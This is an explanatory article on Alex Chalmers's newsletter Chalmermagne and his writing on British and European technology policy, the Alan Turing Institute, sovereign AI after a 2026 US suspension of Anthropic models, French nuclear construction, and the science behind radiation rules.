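# Chalmermagne: Alex Chalmers on European technology, progress and AI policy

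## What is Chalmermagne, and who writes it?

Chalmermagne is a Substack newsletter by Alex Chalmers about technology, finance and policy, mostly in Britain and sometimes in the rest of Europe. The name is a pun on his surname and Charlemagne. Chalmers often starts from something the British government has just said or done, such as picking a town for an AI trial or promising to buy shares in young companies. He writes in a dry tone and criticizes press releases harshly.

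The newsletter directory Reletter listed 21 issues of *Chalmermagne* in late 2026, all free, under the tagline "Systems, markets, technology". It gives the newsletter's age as two years, so *Chalmermagne* began in about 2024. Reletter also labels the newsletter a weekly, which can't be right, because 21 issues in two years is one every five weeks at best, and the newest listed issue dates from around June 2026.

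### The author's other work

Chalmers edited Air Street Press, the publication of Air Street Capital, a venture firm that invests in AI companies. Chalmers then started the Substack, and later joined Works in Progress, a magazine about science, technology and economic history. In May 2026, the biography beside Chalmers's article on radiation, *The bad science behind expensive nuclear*, still described Chalmers as an editor there, "focused on AI and energy". By December, the magazine's *Our authors* page listed Chalmers as a former editor who was now a staff writer at the Cosmos Institute.

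The Cosmos Institute has its headquarters in Austin, Texas, and a research base in Oxford. It runs fellowships and seminars on philosophy and AI, and gives grants to people building AI tools that serve "human autonomy and truth-seeking". Its partners include Google DeepMind and Liberty Fund, an American foundation that promotes classical liberal ideas. Chalmers was writing for the institute by March 2026, while still an editor at the magazine.

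Works in Progress lists eight pieces under Chalmers's name. Four are about nuclear power or radiation, and he co-wrote one of those with Ben Southwood, a founding editor of the magazine. The other four are a history of how London's fifty separate electricity systems became a grid, an article on whether anyone could repeat the success of Airbus, an article on recycling, and a review of Kenneth Pollack's book *Armies of Sand*.

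### A guide to the posts

The dates below are approximate, except where an event fixes them.

- *How not to build an AI Institute* (March 2025) is about the failings of the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, at a time when it was planning mass redundancies and its staff were in open revolt.
- *The UK is losing the Red Queen's Race* (2025) is about Britain, and opens with the scene from Lewis Carroll in which Alice runs hard and gets nowhere.
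- *Rearranging the deckchairs* (September 2025 or soon after) takes up the "record-breaking" £150 billion of investment that the government announced during President Trump's visit.
- *The UK goes nuclear* (late 2025) returns to what Chalmers sees as a contradiction between Britain's technology and climate policies, with nuclear power as the way out.
- *Running out of road* (April 2026) begins with the Technology Secretary, Liz Kendall, tweeting a BBC item about Barnsley, which the UK government had named the country's first "Tech Town" on 3 February.
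- *The definition of insanity* (June 2026) responds to a Sunday Times interview with the Business Secretary, Peter Kyle, who, as City AM's *Peter Kyle vows state will take bigger stakes* also reported, wanted the state to take larger holdings in fast-growing companies.

*Hackernews posts about Chalmers*, facts.dev's index of links from the technology forum Hacker News, lists two more titles, *Economic reality, not vibes, explains Europe's lack of big tech companies* and *Death by a Thousand Roundtables*. The link to the roundtables post uses the newsletter's substack.com address rather than its later domain, so the post may be one of the earliest. Whoever shared the posts may have written these titles. For instance, a user called alexicon (2025) shared the Turing post on 27 March 2025 as *What went wrong with the Alan Turing Institute?*, which is not its title elsewhere.

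### How Chalmers builds a case

The Turing post, *How not to build an AI Institute* (Chalmers, 2025), is a good example of the method. Chalmers writes in the first person and describes interviews with current and former Turing staff, research funders, academics and civil servants, almost all of them anonymous. One former employee remembers colleagues who treated the place as "a fancy coffee room". A former government insider says the institute took 18 months to finish a Covid analysis that a competent team could have done in one month. The story is damning if true, but readers can't check it, and people who agree to talk about a failing employer are not a random sample of its staff.

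The financial evidence is stronger because anyone with the accounts can check it. In 2019, according to Chalmers, the five founding universities paid £5 million into the institute and got £9.8 million back in grants, while the universities that joined later paid in £8 million and got less than £4 million. These figures support the central complaint, that the founders were both customers and suppliers of the body they governed, without relying on unnamed sources. Chalmers also quotes the institute's senior researchers, who defended it by saying that large language models had caught the whole world by surprise, and he singles out its defence and security programme as work worth keeping.

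Chalmers made one correction to the post, in a note dated 2 April. He had criticised Michael Wooldridge, an Oxford computer scientist, for remarks made in January 2025, and had described him as the institute's most senior AI researcher. Wooldridge had left in the summer of 2024 but, as the note explained, the institute's website had continued to list him as current staff. The mistake somewhat weakened the example, because Wooldridge was no longer at the institute when he made the remarks.

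Chalmers returned to the subject in August 2025 in an article for the opinion site UnHerd (2025), after Kyle, then Technology Secretary, had written to tell the institute to refocus on defence and national security. Chalmers relies much less on anonymous sources here than in his earlier piece, and more on the law. He explains that ministers don't choose the institute's chief executive or set its strategy, and that power lies mostly with its main funder, a research council.

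### The firm's "we"

Air Street Press essays need to be read differently. One, on government investment in technology, has no individual byline and uses "we" and "At Air Street" throughout. It describes an AI summit in South Korea as upcoming, so it was written before May 2024. The firm is sceptical of both small grants and grand national projects, and proposes tests that public spending should pass. Some of this is close to what Chalmers later wrote under a personal byline. For example, both texts are scathing about the Turing Institute.

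The resemblance doesn't prove that Chalmers wrote the essay. Someone who edits a firm's publication will pick up the firm's opinions and may well have contributed some of them, and the firm's essays also have to suit its owners. The essay is therefore good evidence of what Air Street Capital thought in early 2024, but Chalmers's signed work is a better guide to his own views.

The owners also have a financial interest. Air Street Press argues against public spending for most of the essay, but makes two exceptions. It wants governments to work with early-stage defence companies, and it wants more computing power for researchers and "early-stage businesses". Both would direct public money or resources towards the kind of young company that venture firms own stakes in. The firm calls its wider programme European Dynamism, by which it means governments and young companies working together on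 strategic problems such as defence, so governments are potential customers for these companies.

The argument may still be right. Britain did have very little computing power for researchers at the time. Air Street counted fewer than 1,000 of the Nvidia A100 chips then standard for AI work. The firm also argued against a state-funded British language model, which some AI start-up would presumably have been glad to build. But where Air Street recommends spending, its case needs support from somebody who doesn't stand to gain.

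The connection extends to at least one passage in the signed posts. Chalmers cites the 2019 *State of AI Report*, by Nathan Benaich and Ian Hogarth, to show that language models were no secret before ChatGPT. Benaich founded Air Street Capital. Hogarth went on to chair the government's AI Safety Institute, whose creation the same post welcomes as a sign that academia's grip is loosening. The passage on the report mentions neither fact. The report did cover language models in 2019, so the point stands, but a reader who knows the connections will see that Chalmers is citing friendly sources.

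### Works in Progress and the progress movement

Works in Progress is one of the main magazines of the progress movement, a loose group of writers and institutes who study what drives scientific, technological and economic advance and argue for removing obstacles to it. The movement got its name in 2019, when the economist Tyler Cowen and Patrick Collison, who runs the payments company Stripe, wrote an article in *The Atlantic* calling for a new discipline of "progress studies". Stripe took on the magazine in 2022.

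The contributors to Works in Progress show how closely connected the movement is. They include Jason Crawford, author of *The Roots of Progress*, who writes on the history of technology and the philosophy of progress, and Caleb Watney, a co-founder of the Institute for Progress, which the magazine Asterisk describes as a think tank focused on innovation policy. The British wing has its own institutions, including the Centre for British Progress. In July 2025, four months after Chalmers's post, the Centre called for the Turing Institute to be "dismantled and rebuilt from the ground up", as UKTN reported in *Alan Turing Institute must be rebuilt from 'ground up', says think tank* (2025).

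A typical article in the magazine finds a place that did something quickly or cheaply and asks how others could copy it. The magazine's articles have covered how Madrid tripled the length of its metro in 12 years, why Japan's railways are the finest in the world, and how France built 40 reactors in a decade. Chalmers wrote the France article, and the Airbus one follows the same plan. This approach is attractive because it shows that the thing can be done, but it starts from successes. A reader learns what France did and much less about countries that tried something similar and failed, so the lesson drawn from France may not be what caused its success. Chalmers's studies of failure, including the Turing post, have the same problem in reverse.

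People in the movement disagree about how much the obstacles matter. The economist Colin O'Reilly, writing in Works in Progress, examined the claim that accumulated regulation has made people three times poorer than they need to be. He concluded that it probably hasn't, but that growing aversion to risk still slows growth a lot.

### Markets, knowledge and AI

Chalmers set out his economic principles most fully outside his Substack, in an essay the Cosmos Institute published on 13 March 2026. *AI won't fix central planning* responds to people who think advanced AI could do the work of markets. The hope is old. In 1962 the computer scientist Victor Glushkov proposed a nationwide network to run the Soviet economy, and later that decade the Polish economist Oskar Lange called the market "a computing device of the pre-electronic age". Lange thought planners had failed because they couldn't process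 information fast enough, and that better machines would fix that.

Chalmers thinks this misreads Friedrich Hayek, the economist who made the best-known case against planning. Hayek separated general knowledge, which people can write down as rules, from knowledge of "the particular circumstances of time and place". A farmer, for example, knows which corner of a field drains badly. In Chalmers's main example, a bank manager senses that something is wrong while meeting a business owner who wants more time to repay a loan. The cues might be posture, speech rhythm or a change since the last meeting, but the manager takes them in all at once and could not list them.

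An obvious objection is that a model could be trained on film of thousands of such meetings. Chalmers takes this seriously, and notes that the philosopher Michael Polanyi thought no amount of theory could replace a driver's skill, yet self-driving cars now work well. He replies that driving happens in a constrained physical world, while the bank manager is interpreting another person and has a reputation to lose. He adds that someone has to choose the training data, and that choice already requires the judgment the model is meant to learn.

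This is the weaker half of the essay. Chalmers grants that one supposedly unteachable skill turned out to be teachable, and so has to explain why the next one won't be. Part of the answer is that AI "falters in complicated social reasoning games", but that is a claim about current models, which each new generation could overturn.

The other half of Chalmers's argument doesn't depend on what models can do. He argues that some of the knowledge a planner would need does not exist until someone takes a risk. Sony's surveys found no demand for a tape player that couldn't record, but its co-founder Akio Morita launched the Walkman anyway in 1979, and people discovered that they wanted one. Even a perfect record of what consumers wanted in 1978 would not have shown this demand, because the product helped create it. This seems right, though it proves a little less than Chalmers wants. It shows that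 somebody has to try things and see what sells, but not that a human has to do it. An AI system that launched products and learned from the sales would still be using the market rather than replacing it.

Oliver Klingefjord and Joe Edelman of the Meaning Alignment Institute propose a more modest alternative to planning that keeps prices. AI intermediaries would bargain for large groups of consumers and pay suppliers for the benefit they deliver, instead of for hours or clicks. Chalmers objects that the intermediary would need a working definition of what is good for people, hidden in a system that few of them would ever inspect.

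A reader commenting on the essay fairly objects to its focus on perfect planning, which may be impossible, when a state with sensors and language models could still plan far more than states do today and do a lot of damage in the process. Most of the newsletter also concerns more limited intervention than the essay argues against. British ministers want to buy stakes, fund institutes and pick towns within a market economy, and none is proposing to abolish prices. Hayek's argument about knowledge doesn't by itself show that any of those policies will fail.

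## Can governments in Europe and Britain buy their way to a technology industry?

Air Street Press had already made a more practical case against this kind of policy in *Why does so much government tech investment deliver so little?*, the unsigned essay that criticises the Turing Institute. The essay dates from the end of 2023, judging by its place in the site's index. The firm complains that European governments fund projects without a good reason, give them too little money, and divide the work among too many parties.

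### Quaero, Gaia-X and the Chips Act

Quaero was a Franco-German attempt to build a rival to Google that could search images and video as well as text. President Jacques Chirac, its main champion, said in 2005 that Europe had to take up the challenge of "the American giants Yahoo! and Google", and compared the plan to Airbus. Air Street Press thinks Chirac mistook the lack of a big European search company for proof that the market had failed.

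Governments and industry put about €400 million into Quaero. The firm calls this level of funding a "death-zone", because it is enough to look expensive and far too little to challenge Google. The partners fell out within a year. The French wanted to work on multimedia and the Germans on text, so the Germans left and raised another $165 million for their own project, which also failed.

Gaia-X is an EU attempt to link cloud services into a shared data infrastructure based on "European values". Its supporters worry about the US Cloud Act, which forces American cloud companies to hand over European users' data when served with a warrant. Air Street replies that European providers already offer to store data inside the EU. That is a fair answer for customers who can find a good enough European provider, but most haven't. *Income, sovereignty, and cohesion* (Herbertson, Lee and colleagues, 2026),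 a London School of Economics paper, reports that three American companies hold more than two thirds of the European cloud market. Like Quaero, Gaia-X also had trouble with its partners. Member states reportedly fought over the board, working groups multiplied, and participants disagreed about how far to let non-European companies in.

The European Chips Act has the widest gap between announced funding and direct investment. The EU announced €43 billion to raise its share of the world semiconductor market from 10% to 20% by 2030. Only €3.3 billion of that was direct investment, most of it taken from other research budgets. Industry insiders thought reaching 20% would probably cost hundreds of billions. Air Street Press also cites chip industry expert Chris Miller, who blames Europe's chip shortages on manufacturers that managed their inventories badly.

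These cases show that the projects went badly, but they are weaker evidence of why. Quaero had a weak rationale, a small budget and feuding partners, so it's hard to tell which made it fail. The remedies also conflict, because ten times the money might have saved Quaero if it was underfunded but would have been a bigger waste if the idea was bad. Airbus, which the essay mentions only as Chirac's comparison, began with two of the same supposed faults: governments wanted a European rival to an American company, and they shared the work among several countries.

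### Five tests for public money

Air Street Press proposes five tests for any public investment in technology:

- Relevance: is there a clear reason for the government to act, when companies or research institutions could?
- Novelty: would the money create a new capability, or copy one that a friendly country already has and shares?
- Insurance: if a friendly country has it, how likely is a cut-off, and would the investment help if one came?
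- Plausibility: is self-reliance really possible, or would the new technology depend on the same foreign suppliers?
- Commitment: can the government spend enough to make it work?

The firm thinks defence passes the five tests. Governments have to be involved because they are the customers. The war in Ukraine has changed what armies need, and the established contractors, which build complicated crewed hardware, are badly placed to work on AI and software. American forces might one day be too busy in the South China Sea to defend Europe's eastern border. American companies don't dominate drones, so European ones could add something new, and working with young companies costs a fraction of what governments spend on large hardware projects. The argument is good on all five tests, but it is also the core of European Dynamism, the programme from which the firm stands to gain.

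Research computing, Air Street's other example, fits the tests less well. Britain's shortage of Nvidia chips gave the government a reason to act. A single team at Meta had more of them than all British researchers combined, and a proposed cluster of 3,000, due by 2026, looked too small. But Nvidia is American, and American cloud companies rent out the same chips, so the case is weak on novelty and plausibility. A better argument for the spending, unrelated to self-reliance, is that research benefits many people who never pay for it.

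### A European model, before and after June 2026

In 2023 some people in Britain wanted a state-backed language model, called BritGPT. Air Street Press dismissed the idea of a "sovereign LLM" in one sentence, as a more expensive Quaero for chatbots. The firm didn't apply the five tests to the idea, but it would have done badly on them. Companies were already building such models, and British customers could buy access to American ones. Few people expected the American government to cut off an ally's access. A British model would also have needed American chips. Britain's whole semiconductor strategy came to £1 billion, so ministers were unlikely to match what the leading AI companies spent.

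An actual cut-off happened on 12 June 2026. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government ordered the company to stop all foreign nationals from using its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign staff. The company could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. The government was worried about a jailbreak, a way round a model's safeguards. Anthropic considered this one minor and said other public models could find the same software flaws without a jailbreak.

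The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives 1 July as the day access returned. The Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, kept the right to reimpose them (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). OpenAI had meanwhile limited its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners at the government's request. Anthropic also promised to let federal authorities test future models before release (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). Some European lawmakers called Washington's power a "kill switch". They had a point, and the insurance test should now treat a cut-off as much more likely than it seemed in 2023.

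The test also requires that the investment would help, and a European model would have helped very little in June. Only Anthropic's two newest models became unavailable, for less than three weeks. Its older models remained available, as did competitors such as OpenAI's GPT-5.5, so a European substitute would have been useful only if it was better than all of them. It would matter much more in a longer or wider ban.

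In *Nineteen thoughts on AI and Europe*, written with a colleague days after the order, Grimm doubts that foreigners were the target. On this reading, the administration wanted to shut the model down for Americans too, and export controls were the easiest way to do it. Grimm's main argument against a European model is the cost. Meta will spend $125 billion on chips this year, more than Germany spends on defence, and still isn't catching up with the leaders. Mistral, a French company and Europe's best-known AI developer, reported revenue less than 1% of Anthropic's. Customers want the best model even when its lead is small, so a company in second place earns almost nothing and can't pay for its next attempt. Grimm accepts that followers could catch up if progress slowed.

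This makes the commitment test very hard to pass for a model meant to match the American ones. A backup would be cheaper, and a hospital that had lost every American model would still benefit from one that was a year behind. A EuroStack supporter commenting under Grimm's essay wants Europe to build models "even if we remain steps behind the frontier". The backup would still run on American chips, but chips already in a European data centre would keep working after an export ban, whereas Fable stopped working at once. The difficulty would be persuading governments to keep paying for a worse model while better ones were available.

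Grimm would rather Europe protected itself by becoming a valuable customer. Nvidia lobbies Washington for permission to sell chips to China because it wants the business, and American AI companies might do the same for Europe. Grimm adds that Singapore, Taiwan and South Korea got rich by joining global manufacturing, while Mexico, Argentina and Brazil lost decades trying to replace imports. Taiwan and South Korea fit this argument poorly, because both governments also backed their own industries heavily, and Taiwan's helped to found the chipmaker TSMC. The June order is also a problem for Grimm's argument, because the administration issued it even though it took a product away from hundreds of millions of people, at an obvious cost to an American company.

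*Europe 2031*, a fictional scenario by eight researchers, investors and think-tank staff, came out just before the order and predicted a cut-off in 2029. Maximilian Negele, one of the eight, defended it in *Is Europe Getting AI Wrong?*, a podcast debate hosted by Jahangir (2026). *Europe 2031* calls for about 15% of the world's computing power to be on European soil by 2031, and would let American companies build the data centres if European ones won't. If Washington then restricted a model, Europe could threaten to shut them down.

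Frederike Kaltheuner, an adviser to the AI Now Institute, replied that this would take as much extra electricity as Germany used in 2024. She also doubted that the threat would restrain an administration that has already acted against its own economic interests. The plan also assumes that the best models will keep improving, stay well ahead of the rest and earn most of the money. If customers come to treat several models as interchangeable, Europe will have made an enormous bet on a mistaken assumption.

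### Would another Airbus work?

Diane Coyle, a Cambridge economist, takes Chirac's comparison seriously. In Social Europe's *Why Europe Needs Its Own AI Infrastructure* (2025), she proposes an "Airbus for AI", funded by governments and run by a commercial company. Much of the government help could be non-cash, such as time on public computers, government data that American companies can't get, and promises to buy the product. Airbus gave each participating country a part of the supply chain. Air Street would see this as splitting the work among too many parties, but Coyle sees it as a way of dealing with domestic politics.

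Herbertson and colleagues argue that this kind of planning suited large engineering systems such as airliners and high-speed trains, but doesn't suit breakthrough technology today. They offer little evidence for this, but the speed of change in AI supports them. An airliner can sell for decades, whereas Grimm found Anthropic's previous model "painful to use" within days of trying Fable. A consortium that took three years to agree on the design of an AI model would deliver something obsolete.

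EuroStack, a campaign by more than 300 European technology companies, wants industry to lead instead. It asks public bodies to buy European, helps private customers find European suppliers, and looks for private investment. In Escape Forward's *Again*, one of its campaigners says that the aim is to expand Europe's own capacity and that replacing all American technology would be impossible. The campaigner also rejects a Bertelsmann report's estimate that the idea would cost €300 billion.

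This avoids most of Air Street's objections, since there is no central project and companies still have to make products that work. But when a public body has to buy a worse or more expensive product, its users bear the loss, which never appears in a budget as a subsidy. Grimm opposes "Buy European" rules for AI because they could mean less useful models with more security holes. The loss is probably smaller for office software, where the German state of Schleswig-Holstein is replacing Microsoft products with open-source ones.

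### Why Europe fell behind

The right remedy depends on why Europe has so few large technology companies. Regulation is one common explanation. Herbertson and colleagues offer another, based on Europe's income per person, which was about 15% below the American level in 2002 and 30% below it by 2023. They blame this gap on Europe's failure at "first-mover" innovation, which means creating new kinds of technology. Europe is better at improving and spreading existing technology.

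They trace this to several weaknesses. European venture capital averaged 0.3% of GDP over the decade to 2024, less than a third of the American rate. Ten of the twelve American companies that spend most on research had venture funding when they were young, while none of the top European spenders did. Restructuring a company can cost six to ten times as much in Europe as in the United States. Europe also has almost no cities of six to ten million people, a size at which American cities are often highly innovative. EU research grants favour safe, collaborative projects.

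According to the paper, each of these weaknesses also makes the others harder to fix. Extra venture money does little if investors expect young companies to hit barriers as they grow, and voters won't accept looser labour laws until they believe growth will follow. The paper therefore proposes that a group of willing countries, including Britain, make all the changes at once and borrow about €1 trillion a year to pay for them.

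They support this with a simple game-theory model. When investment in innovation is low everywhere, private companies have no reason to invest. Governments in the group first commit to public spending and reforms, which lifts every country above that low level. Each country's companies then gain from what the others invent, so German investment makes French investment more worthwhile, and vice versa. Both countries keep raising investment until neither gains from adding more, and by then investment is much higher than before. The model shows that Europe could escape low investment this way if companies respond as the authors assume. It doesn't estimate how strongly they would respond, which a government would want to know before borrowing its share of €1 trillion.

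The authors agree with Air Street that no government has ever planned a world-class innovation cluster into existence, and that governments can only create the conditions for one.

*Europe's great tech mirage*, an op-ed in The Parliament Magazine, argues that Europe let American companies compete on equal terms, so local challengers faced giants from the start with no advantage of their own. It suggests that Europe should have given its own firms major government IT contracts. This protection might have given them time, but if the LSE argument is right, many would still have struggled to raise money, hire quickly and grow.

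The economist Paul Krugman questions whether the gap matters much. Escape Forward relays his argument that technology made the American West more productive without raising ordinary people's living standards there faster than elsewhere in the country. Herbertson and colleagues would answer that a country's total income still determines what it can spend on defence and independence from its allies.

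### Chalmers on British announcements

Chalmers's own posts on industrial policy are about Britain. *Rearranging the deckchairs* opens by calling the official communications around President Trump's visit "Pravda-esque" and attributing the press releases to "Gov.UK GPT". The UK government's *Record-breaking £150bn investment unveiled during US State Visit* announced £100 billion from the investment firm Blackstone over ten years, and more than 7,600 jobs across the whole package. Fortune's *Big Tech's billions accompany Donald Trump to the UK* (2025) put the technology companies' AI pledges at £31 billion, including £22 billion from Microsoft.

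These are pledges of private money, so ministers weren't repeating Quaero. But £150 billion for 7,600 jobs is about £20 million per job, which makes the jobs a poor reason to celebrate the investment. Some of the building was also slow to start. The Essex site of a supercomputer due to go live later in the year was still a scaffolding yard in March, according to an April column in The National (2026). *A Big, Beautiful US Investment Boost for the UK Tech Sector?*, from the defence think tank RUSI, criticised ministers for ignoring whether so much American money would make it harder to tax American companies or keep an independent policy.

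Supporters of the Essex project described it as "sovereign compute", meaning that Britain would run AI models in domestic data centres. The June order shows that this alone does little to protect British users' access. The order applied to users by nationality, wherever they were, so a British user of Fable would have lost access even if the model ran on computers in Essex.

In *Running out of road*, Chalmers writes that Liz Kendall's tweet about Barnsley "mystified and horrified my Twitter timeline in equal measure". In the UK government announcement, Kendall gave a reasonable enough case for the Barnsley Tech Town, arguing that if AI can help young people learn, make local businesses more productive and improve public services there, the rest of the country can copy what works. techUK's *Barnsley named UK's first 'Tech Town'* (2026) describes a plan covering health, education, public services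 and business.

Barnsley is therefore a trial of using AI, and the government doesn't need it to produce a British Google. Grimm's argument even supports the trial, since he thinks poorer economies catch up by adopting foreign technology. But a trial is only useful if someone compares its results with those of similar towns. According to Barnsley Council's *Barnsley launches phase one of the National Centre for Digital Technologies* (2026), by May the town had a new digital campus, the first phase of the centre, and some Yorkshire Rose sculptures symbolising its status. None of these shows whether AI has improved a school or a clinic.

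Peter Kyle's plan for state stakes, which Chalmers discusses in *The definition of insanity*, puts public money at risk. Kyle's main worry is that Britain creates good companies and then loses them. The usual example is Arm, the Cambridge chip designer, which listed in New York and is now worth around $370 billion, according to City AM. The state has put £25 million into Kraken, a software company that grew out of Octopus Energy, and committed another £25 million to Wayve, which makes self-driving technology. City AM's *Investor hits out at Peter Kyle for 'picking winners'* quotes Kyle as saying that he is "picking winners" and that some bets will fail.

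Accepting failure is sensible, because venture investors make most of their money from a few successes. The investor Luke Johnson called the policy a "socialist government playing at venture capital" and predicted that taxpayers would lose. Governments find it hard to let a company fail once ministers have praised it. Britain did let the battery start-up Britishvolt fail, and Air Street Press was pleased that the company was denied £100 million.

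The small size of the stakes is a bigger weakness. London start-ups raised £13.3 billion in 2025, so £25 million is unlikely to decide whether a successful company stays, and a holding that small would not have kept Arm's listing in London. The LSE paper identifies a shortage of money for growing companies, but argues that investors would come if Europe had more companies worth backing.

Kendall gives a better reason to support Wayve in particular. The Next Web (2026) reported that Kendall told a podcast that without British companies in driverless cars, "we'll end up reliant on US companies". Alphabet's Waymo and China's Baidu both want to run robotaxis in London, so in this case, at least, dependence on foreign companies is a real prospect. But Kyle also wants the state to clear obstacles for the companies it invests in, and officials have reportedly already helped Wayve with regulation.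 The government would then be setting the rules for London's robotaxis while owning part of one competitor.

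## Why is nuclear power central to the case for progress?

Chalmers opens *The UK goes nuclear* (excerpted on Reletter) by saying that Britain's technology and climate policies contradict each other and that nuclear power is the only way to resolve this. He rules out wind and solar as the way forward.

Other supporters of nuclear power usually explain the contradiction by pointing to data centres. According to *How red tape holds back nuclear power*, a Substack post by another writer, British businesses already pay more for power than any others in the world. Ministers want to electrify heating and transport while attracting AI companies. But data centres run day and night and can't easily cut their demand when the wind drops, so the grid needs more backup, most obviously gas, which is expensive and dirty.

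The economist John Fingleton, who led a government review of nuclear regulation, goes further. He told the prime minister in *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (Fingleton, 2025) that Britain can't be an AI superpower unless it also leads in advanced nuclear technology. This is too strong, because Ireland has no nuclear power stations and data centres still use over a fifth of its electricity. Nuclear power would let Britain run data centres without burning more gas, but other low-carbon sources might too.

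### How France built 40 reactors

Chalmers's main example of fast construction is France. He tells the story in Works in Progress' *Liberté, égalité, radioactivité* (2025).

In the 1960s the French nuclear programme was a mess. The atomic energy commission, the CEA, wanted gas-graphite reactors, which ran on natural uranium and also made plutonium for bombs. The state electricity company, EDF, preferred an American design, the pressurised water reactor, and expected it to be 20–30% cheaper even after paying for enriched fuel. Charles de Gaulle insisted on a French design. After he left office EDF won, partly by arguing that cheap, reliable electricity was more patriotic than an inefficient all-French reactor. France then reduced its dependence on foreign oil by licensing foreign technology, which might be a useful lesson for supporters of sovereign AI models.

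The 1973 oil embargo hit France hard because imported oil met 70% of its energy needs. EDF ordered 16 reactors in 1974 under a plan named after the prime minister, Pierre Messmer. The number of French reactors in commercial operation rose from 15 to 55 during the 1980s, and a typical reactor took about six years to build.

EDF ordered standard reactors in bulk for sites it had already screened. These orders allowed Framatome, which made much of the equipment, to invest in a giant forging press that produced four or five identical pressure-vessel shells a year. Engineers who thought of an improvement usually had to save it for the next series. EDF, the CEA and other government experts settled safety standards in near-total secrecy, and parliament had almost no say. Towns that accepted a reactor benefited financially. Residents of Avoine, next to the Chinon plant, paid a local tax of 0.1%,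 against a regional average of 12%.

Chalmers says little about how EDF financed its plants. LSE's *Pricing power* (2023) partly explains this. EDF used its own revenue and outside funds, and it charged more at peak hours, which held demand down until there was enough to justify another plant.

According to Chalmers, French reactors in the 1970s cost a third to a half of what American ones had come to cost, excluding interest. French costs then doubled by the late 1990s, while American costs quadrupled.

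Jack Devanney, a prominent critic of radiation rules, liked the article but thinks Chalmers gives standardisation too much credit. In *The standardization myth*, Devanney attributes France's success to the lack of an independent regulator. He finds no sign that French costs fell with experience, as they should have if standardisation was the cause. Chalmers's partial answer is that EDF kept moving to bigger and more complicated reactors, so its builders had to keep learning new designs. But France had standard designs, a single buyer and a favourable safety system at the same time, so we can't tell from France alone which mattered most.

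Standard designs also carry a risk, because reactors of the same type can share a fault. The World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Power in France* reports that stress corrosion, a form of cracking, affected pipes in some French reactor series much more than in others.

The French programme is also a little awkward for Chalmers, who has written against central planning. The planners had the advantage that Westinghouse had already developed the reactor and that electricity is a simple product. They did much worse at predicting demand, which they expected to grow by 7% a year, and thought France might need as many as 170 reactors by 2000. By the mid-1980s many plants were running well below capacity, and the government limited new construction to one reactor a year. It froze orders in 1991. When EDF started building again in the 2000s with Flamanville-3, the industry had largely forgotten how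 to build reactors, and the project overran by 12 years and €11 billion.

### From fruit flies to air filters

In *The bad science behind expensive nuclear*, Chalmers blames much of the cost of reactors on the linear no-threshold model, the assumption that radiation harm rises in proportion to dose and that no dose is harmless.

For example, suppose a dose of 1,000 millisieverts raises a person's chance of dying of cancer by five percentage points. Under the linear model, a CT scan of 10 millisieverts raises it by a hundredth as much, or one in 2,000. The model therefore predicts one extra death if 2,000 people each have a scan, and also if 200,000 people each receive 0.1 millisieverts. If doses below, say, 5 millisieverts were harmless, the scans would still carry a risk but the 0.1-millisievert doses would not.

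The model came from research on fruit flies. In 1927 the geneticist Hermann Muller found that X-rays greatly increased mutations in the flies' sperm cells, and he later reported that the number of mutations was proportional to the dose. In his 1946 Nobel lecture he said there was no safe threshold. Other scientists doubted that results from flies exposed to doses far above natural background radiation applied to people.

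Nuclear weapons testing then made the dispute political. The US Atomic Energy Commission ran the tests and regulated civilian reactors. In 1954 a test in the Pacific dropped fallout on the island of Rongelap, whose people received about 2,000 millisieverts in three days. The commission played down the harm, and in 1955 it stopped Muller from presenting a paper at a UN conference. Chalmers thinks this evasiveness radicalised the geneticists. In 1956 a National Academy of Sciences committee adopted their view that genetic harm accumulated and had no minimum dose, although its pathologists were unconvinced. The children of Hiroshima and Nagasaki survivors later did not show the genetic damage the geneticists had predicted. Later committees concentrated on cancer instead, but still assumed that even very low doses did harm.

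This history helps explain why regulators adopted the model, but it doesn't show the model is wrong. The case for the model today rests on evidence about cancer in people.

Chalmers then explains how the model makes reactors expensive. It implies that any reduction in dose does some good, so regulators require exposure to be "as low as reasonably achievable", or ALARA. Under the British version, a company has to adopt a safety measure unless the cost is "grossly disproportionate" to the benefit. Companies rarely challenge a demand, because they need a licence from the regulator that made it. Any equipment they have to add requires more materials and labour, and redesigning the plant causes delays, which increase interest payments.

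His best example is a reactor that GE Hitachi wanted to build in Wales. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) spent four and a half years assessing the design and demanded bulky filters on the ventilation ducts, among other changes. GE Hitachi said the filters would reduce radiation exposure by 0.0001 millisieverts a year, about as much as a person gets from eating a banana.

With the risk figure used above, that reduction would save one life a year for every 200 million people exposed. If a million people benefited for 60 years, the filters would prevent about 0.3 deaths. Even at £10 million a life, that is worth only £3 million. The International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP), which recommends standards worldwide, warns against predicting deaths from such tiny doses, so the calculation is only a rough guide. But it suggests that somebody who believed the linear model could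 still reject expensive filters. Several readers who commented on the Works in Progress newsletter therefore seem right to accept the model and blame ALARA for ignoring cost.

### How harmful are low doses?

Radiation-protection bodies still use the linear model, though more cautiously than Chalmers's critics sometimes suggest. One commenter, a former secretary to a British government committee on radiation, called the article "bad science", saying that every official body agrees no dose is safe. But the ICRP accepts that some tissues may have a threshold, and it treats slow exposure as half as harmful as the same dose received quickly. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission describes the model as a basis for regulation, not a way to measure the risk of low doses. In 2005 the French academies of science and medicine doubted its validity below 100 millisieverts.

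Levinger (2016), in *The linear no-threshold theory*, argues that there is strong evidence for a linear effect in people from about 50 millisieverts up. Below that, good statistics are hard to get, as an MIT OpenCourseWare lecture explains. If 10,000 people each received 10 millisieverts, the calculation in the example above would give five extra cancer deaths. Around 2,000 of them would probably die of cancer anyway, and that number could easily vary by 45 through chance, so a study of this size that found no effect would tell us very little.

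Some of Chalmers's evidence comes from larger groups or higher doses. Researchers at Johns Hopkins studied 372,000 American shipyard workers and found no radiation-related increase in cancer. In Taiwan, about 10,000 people lived in flats built with radioactive steel, and Chalmers gives their average dose as 400 millisieverts. The linear model would predict about 200 extra deaths over their lifetimes, enough that they should be noticeable, but Chalmers reports that the residents' overall cancer rate was lower than normal. If the dose estimate is right, this is evidence against the model, although many of the residents may not yet have reached the age when cancer is common.

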